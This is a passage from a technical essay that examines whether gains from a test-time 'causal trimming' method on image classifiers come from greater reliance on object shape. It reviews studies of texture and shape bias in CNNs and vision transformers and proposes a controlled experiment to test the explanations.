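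The GradCAM maps before and after trimming are also hard to compare when the predicted class changes. Each map highlights the regions that support the class the network predicted. If trimming corrects a misclassified jellyfish, the earlier map is for the wrong class and the later one is for "jellyfish", so the highlighted regions could differ even if the network used the same features throughout.

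Finally, the examples are a few dozen pictures at most, too few to represent 30,000. If they are typical, they mainly suggest that trimmed predictions depend less on the background. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model relies on shape, because a network can ignore the background and still recognise a meerkat by its fur.

### Shape against texture

Researchers began to measure shape reliance because of the surprising finding that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. CNNs, such as ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters, and many people had assumed that they recognise objects by assembling edges into shapes. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

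They made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a close-up of elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 81.4% probability. People mostly answer "cat" for a cat repainted in elephant skin, but the model's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%).

The usual test set has 1,200 such cue-conflict images in 16 broad classes, such as cat, clock and truck. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

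shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a standard ResNet-50 gave the shape's class on 11.7% of the images and the texture's class on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%. This calculation excludes the other 40% of the images, on which the network gave neither answer. People's shape bias is about 96%.

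Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, so it can rise without any improvement at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to work out how far an image had been rotated, then fitted a new final layer for ordinary classes. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained on labels. It gave only slightly more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%), and its shape bias was higher mainly because it gave far fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%). Trimming could produce the same effect by making the network worse at recognising texture.

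Geirhos and Michaelis also showed that the preference for texture isn't built into the network's design. They used style transfer to restyle the ImageNet training photographs into Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class. When they trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on these images, it learned to rely on shape. They claim in their subtitle that a higher shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, which makes shape an attractive explanation for gains under distribution shift.

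Hermann and colleagues traced the texture preference mostly to the training images and their augmentation. Random cropping is one cause, because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of texture, such as fur or bark. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. AlexNet and two other networks also had a higher shape bias with central crops.

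Augmentations that change an image's appearance raised shape bias, whereas random crops lowered it. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 25.8% when it was trained with colour distortion, 25.2% with blur and 30.7% with random noise. Rotation by quarter turns left it at 19.4%, and Cutout gave 21.4%. AutoAugment's colour and tone operations may therefore raise shape bias somewhat, but Liu and colleagues' ImageNet network had already been trained with them, so its baseline score includes any such benefit.

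Another experiment by Hermann and colleagues favours the shape explanation. They froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the hidden-layer activations, to test whether the shape in a cue-conflict image could still be recovered. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, these classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. In ResNet-50, just before the activations are averaged over the image, they identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. The networks therefore held much more shape information than their outputs showed.

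Causal trimming needs this kind of hidden information. However, shape became harder to recover towards the output, after the averaging step in ResNet-50 and through the last layers in AlexNet. Because trimming edits only the final representation, it can uncover shape information that the network has kept to the end, but it can't restore what earlier layers have discarded.

### Whether more shape bias means more robustness

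If robustness followed from shape bias, a gain on ImageNet-R would at least be indirect evidence of greater reliance on shape. Hermann and colleagues added alterations one after another during training and measured both shape bias and robustness. The sketch column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
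|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + altering images more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The sketch results give only weak support for a link between shape bias and accuracy. The network in the sixth row chooses shape over texture most of the time, and its accuracy on sketches is 8 points above the baseline. But colour distortion alone added 5.7 of those points while raising shape bias by only 6.3. Between the fourth row and the last, shape bias rose by 26 points and sketch accuracy by 0.7. Sketches have no colour, so a network that has learned to cope with odd colours would do better on them whether or not it relies more on shape.

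Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested the link on a wider range of alterations. They trained 40 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, 39 with a different augmentation each and one with none. They tested each network on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets contain changes in style (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised pictures and cue-conflict images), and the other 12 contain noise, blur and similar damage.

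Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the noise sets. Golpayegani and colleagues therefore reject the idea that raising shape bias causes robustness, and advise developers to target robustness directly. Part of the relation on the style sets also comes from how shape bias is measured. It is calculated from the cue-conflict images, which are one of the five sets, so a network that gives more shape answers gains on both measures.

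Some augmentations with no obvious connection to shape helped on both groups. Shifting the training images sideways raised accuracy on the noise sets from 43.0% to 46.8% and on the style sets from 28.9% to 33.2%. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that this helps because objects in ImageNet are usually centred, and shifting the images removes that pattern. Darkening the images gave the best overall result, which they attribute to ImageNet's narrow range of lighting. Both changes leave shape intact, as RandAugment's do, but the explanations for their gains don't involve shape.

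Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The fixed architecture matters because earlier studies had mixed architectures, which affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the networks on ordinary photographs (including ImageNet-V2), damaged images, changes of concept (ImageNet-R, sketches and stylised images) and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to mislead a network.

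On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. On the concept sets, accuracy had a moderate positive correlation with shape bias, but only among networks that weren't trained on adversarial attacks. Among networks that were, accuracy peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. Across all the networks, shape bias didn't explain robustness.

So a gain on ImageNet-R is compatible with a higher shape bias, but it is weak evidence of one, since many networks reach the same accuracy with very different biases. The small gain on ImageNet-V2 fits the shape explanation even less well, because networks with more shape bias did worse on that kind of photograph in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison. But their comparison concerns training, and trimming a finished network might have a different effect.

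Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, show how a high shape bias can arise from a lack of texture in the training images. They trained networks on six sets of artificial images and tested them on small ImageNet photographs. The set that produced the highest shape bias came from an untrained image generator, and its images look smooth and contain very little texture. The networks trained on it did not do best on the photographs, and they had probably not learned shapes especially well.

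### Removing a feature instead of setting two against each other

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three faults in the cue-conflict test.

- Style transfer carries over more than texture. A boat repainted with a chair's texture also takes on the chair's colours and pieces of its contours, so a "chair" answer need not come from texture.
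- The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Networks that add up local evidence across an image therefore receive more evidence for the texture's class.
- People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the classes as silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object to inferring what a network relies on from which feature it prefers when shape and texture conflict. A network may follow the texture because it is more conspicuous, even if it would lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs without it. They therefore measure reliance by weakening one feature at a time and recording how much accuracy remains.

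They disrupt shape by shuffling square patches of the image, as DeYO does. A 3 by 3 grid breaks the overall outline, which they call global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, or local shape. They weaken texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale.

The comparison with people used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad classes. Twenty participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, in one randomly chosen version, and picked a class from a list of names instead of icons. The networks saw the same images. The table gives relative accuracy, accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 appears twice, once with basic training and once with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation.

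| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With texture smoothed | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

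The ResNet-50 with basic training keeps about 80% of its accuracy when the filter smooths the texture, but only 28% when shuffling breaks up the local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape rather than texture. They also find that training can reduce this dependence, and that CLIP comes closest to people, perhaps because it was trained on captions. To explain the gains fully in terms of shape, one would have to specify the kind of shape, since a network can depend heavily on a beak or a wheel and very little on the whole outline.

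The contrast between 80% and 28% is probably too strong, because the two alterations are not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured fine detail and edge structure, and found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape might reduce accuracy far more. They also tried stronger smoothing, but it destroyed edges as well.

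The choice of photographs may also favour the networks, because most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing the texture cut the average relative accuracy of a class to 62%, and shuffling cut it to 24%. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions include corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which are identified in large part by their surface. But losing more than a third of relative accuracy when texture is smoothed is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

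The scoring rule also affects the figures. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the right class had more than half of the probability. When they took the most probable class instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape rather than 28%, but the ranking of the features did not change.

Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't have, and these might lower a network's accuracy. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams of a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The seams can therefore account for up to about half of this network's lost accuracy, although they also interrupt some of the object's contours. The seams mattered much less for ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network, which kept 91% of its accuracy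 with the seams alone and 35% with the full shuffle.

There is also evidence that image models rely on texture. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) ran a network on artificial pictures of textures, such as stripes and grids, and recorded which object classes it predicted for each texture. They then assigned a texture to every unaltered photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with the texture that dominates their class than on photographs with other textures. Among natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify, more than 90% had a texture that does not dominate their true class.

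Some of this result follows from the method, which exaggerates the connection between texture and error. Hoak and colleagues assign a photograph the texture whose typical class predictions most resemble the network's predictions for that photograph. If the network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, the procedure will tend to assign it a texture that goes with honeycombs, which won't match the true class. The assigned textures aren't arbitrary, though, since people chose the same one from four options 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

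The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues measure what a network needs to classify easy photographs correctly, while Hoak and colleagues look for what misleads it on hard ones. A network could depend mainly on a bird's local shape and still misclassify the bird when its surroundings look like a honeycomb. Causal trimming's gains come from images that the network had misclassified, so evidence from easy photographs doesn't settle what trimming does on those images.

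### Tasks where shape doesn't decide the label

The shape explanation also assumes that an augmentation recipe that preserves shape also preserves the label. Burgert and colleagues repeated their measurements with ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial or satellite images. For each dataset, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is accuracy on the original images.

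Networks for medical images depended less on shape and more on colour than networks for everyday photographs. Turning the images grey substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which include tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Networks for aerial images depended most on texture, and smoothing it reduced performance on all five aerial datasets. This makes sense for classes such as farmland or residential areas, which have a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline.

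An alteration that preserves shape can therefore remove the evidence for the label. Blurring a field of crops keeps its boundary but may make it look like bare ground. RandAugment may do the same to tissue slides, and the causal features that Liu and colleagues suspect in the first principal component in those slides need not be related to shape.

Burgert and colleagues measure what a network uses, which may differ from what determines the label. A medical network can depend on colour because a disease changes the colour of tissue, or because one hospital stains its slides darker and treats more cancer patients. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, varying the stain in training greatly improved accuracy at a new hospital, so at least some of the dependence on colour there is harmful. Telling the useful dependence from the harmful kind requires knowledge of the task.

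Causal trimming also helps on data without objects, such as the written comments. On Birdcalls, the only "shape" in a spectrogram is the rise and fall of a call's pitch over time. A return to relying on object shape can't explain the gains in these cases, so it is less likely to be the whole explanation for photographs.

### Other explanations of the gains

The improvement on ImageNet-R could have occurred without the network relying more on object outlines. Trimming may make the network less sensitive to colour and tone, since most of the alterations change those. Cartoons and paintings have unusual colours, and a network that ignores colour could still identify the objects in them by the same local edges and surfaces as before. The network may also depend less on background, which would fit the heatmaps.

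Another possibility is that trimming corrects an error that many images share. In drawings, the change of style may shift most representations in a similar direction and favour certain classes. If the copies vary along that direction, trimming removes the shift from every image, and averaging the prototypes spreads the correction further. The running-mean correction of Murphy and colleagues gained about a point on ImageNet-R without altered copies, so a shared correction could account for a good part of trimming's gain.

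Oracle selection probably inflates the gains as well, and could explain the whole of the small one on ImageNet-V2.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Predictions rest more on shape | The relative gain grows when texture is smoothed and shrinks or reverses when the pieces are shuffled |
| Predictions rest less on colour and tone | The relative gain survives shuffling and shrinks on grey images with equalised contrast |
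| Predictions rest less on background | The gain shrinks when plain grey replaces the background |
| Trimming corrects an error that many images share | Directions taken from other images work about as well as an image's own |
| The settings fit the test images | The gain shrinks on images that played no part in choosing the settings |

These explanations can be true together, and an experiment could estimate how much each contributes.

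### An experiment that would decide

The experiment would use the ViT-B/32 network and the ImageNet-R images of Liu and colleagues, and apply the alterations of Burgert and colleagues before and after trimming. The settings need to be chosen in advance, for example on a tenth of the images, and the results reported on the rest.

1. For each intact image, make RandAugment copies, find the directions to trim, and compute the averaged prototypes in the usual way.
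2. Make several altered versions of the same image, with shuffled pieces, smoothed texture, no colour, or only the seams of a shuffle.
3. Classify the original and every altered version with the unadapted network.
4. Classify them again after trimming along the directions from step 1.
5. Compare the relative accuracy before and after trimming for each alteration.

If the software estimated new directions for a shuffled image, a change in accuracy could come from those directions and not from the missing shape. Taking the directions from the intact image avoids this problem and saves computation, because each altered version then needs only one forward pass.

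Accuracy on shuffled images is much lower than on the originals, so any gain in points is smaller too, and a relative measure is needed. Burgert and colleagues subtract the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.5% for 200 classes, from both scores and divide the shuffled result by the original one. Suppose the unadapted network scores 41.83% on the originals and 12% on shuffled images. Its relative accuracy is 11.5 / 41.33, or 28%. Trimming raises the score on the originals to 43.59%. If the trimmed network scores 9% on shuffled images, its relative accuracy falls to 20%, which means it depends more on shape. If it scores 14%, its relative accuracy rises to 31%, which means it depends less on shape.

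This network processes images in squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so the size of the shuffled pieces matters. On a 224-pixel image, a 6 by 6 grid cuts through these squares, while a 7 by 7 grid matches them exactly. With the 7 by 7 grid, the network receives the same 49 squares in a different order, so only their arrangement changes. Coarser grids would show whether any effect comes from the object's whole outline or from its parts.

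The most informative control is to trim with copies that destroy shape, made by shuffling the pieces of each image. These copies have the same colours and local textures but different arrangements, so the directions along which they vary should carry information about arrangement. If the gains come from shape, trimming these directions should lower accuracy. If it raises accuracy about as much as RandAugment does, the gains don't come from preserving shape. Unlike in DeYO, the shuffled copies would serve to remove shape from the representation. Shuffling also adds seams between the pieces, so a second set of copies, with random seams on an intact image, would show how much of the effect the seams produce.

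Another control replaces each image's directions with those from a randomly chosen image of a different class. Trimming would remove the same number of components, but they would no longer be specific to the image. A similar gain would suggest that the correction is shared across images.

It would also help to look separately at the images that trimming corrects. If shape is the reason, shuffling the pieces of these images should make the network misclassify them again more often than smoothing their texture does. Comparing them with images that the network had right all along would be misleading, because newly corrected answers tend to have narrow margins and almost any alteration will overturn some of them. The two alterations must also be about equally strong by the measures of Burgert and colleagues, or the stronger one will appear to matter more.

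The cue-conflict test could be a supplement if the results list shape and texture answers separately. The test has 1,200 images, and answers match either cue on about 60% of them, so a shape bias near 20% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the set reuses a small number of shapes and textures. A method that changes accuracy by less than two points may well change shape bias by too little to detect.

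Running the three sets of copies (RandAugment, shuffled and seams only) would take about 11.6 million forward passes at 128 copies per image, three times as many as trimming ImageNet-R once. Camelyon17 would need a different main comparison, since shuffling can move a tumour out of the central region that determines the label. A more useful test there would be to remove the colour while leaving the cells in place, or to smooth the cells while leaving the colour.
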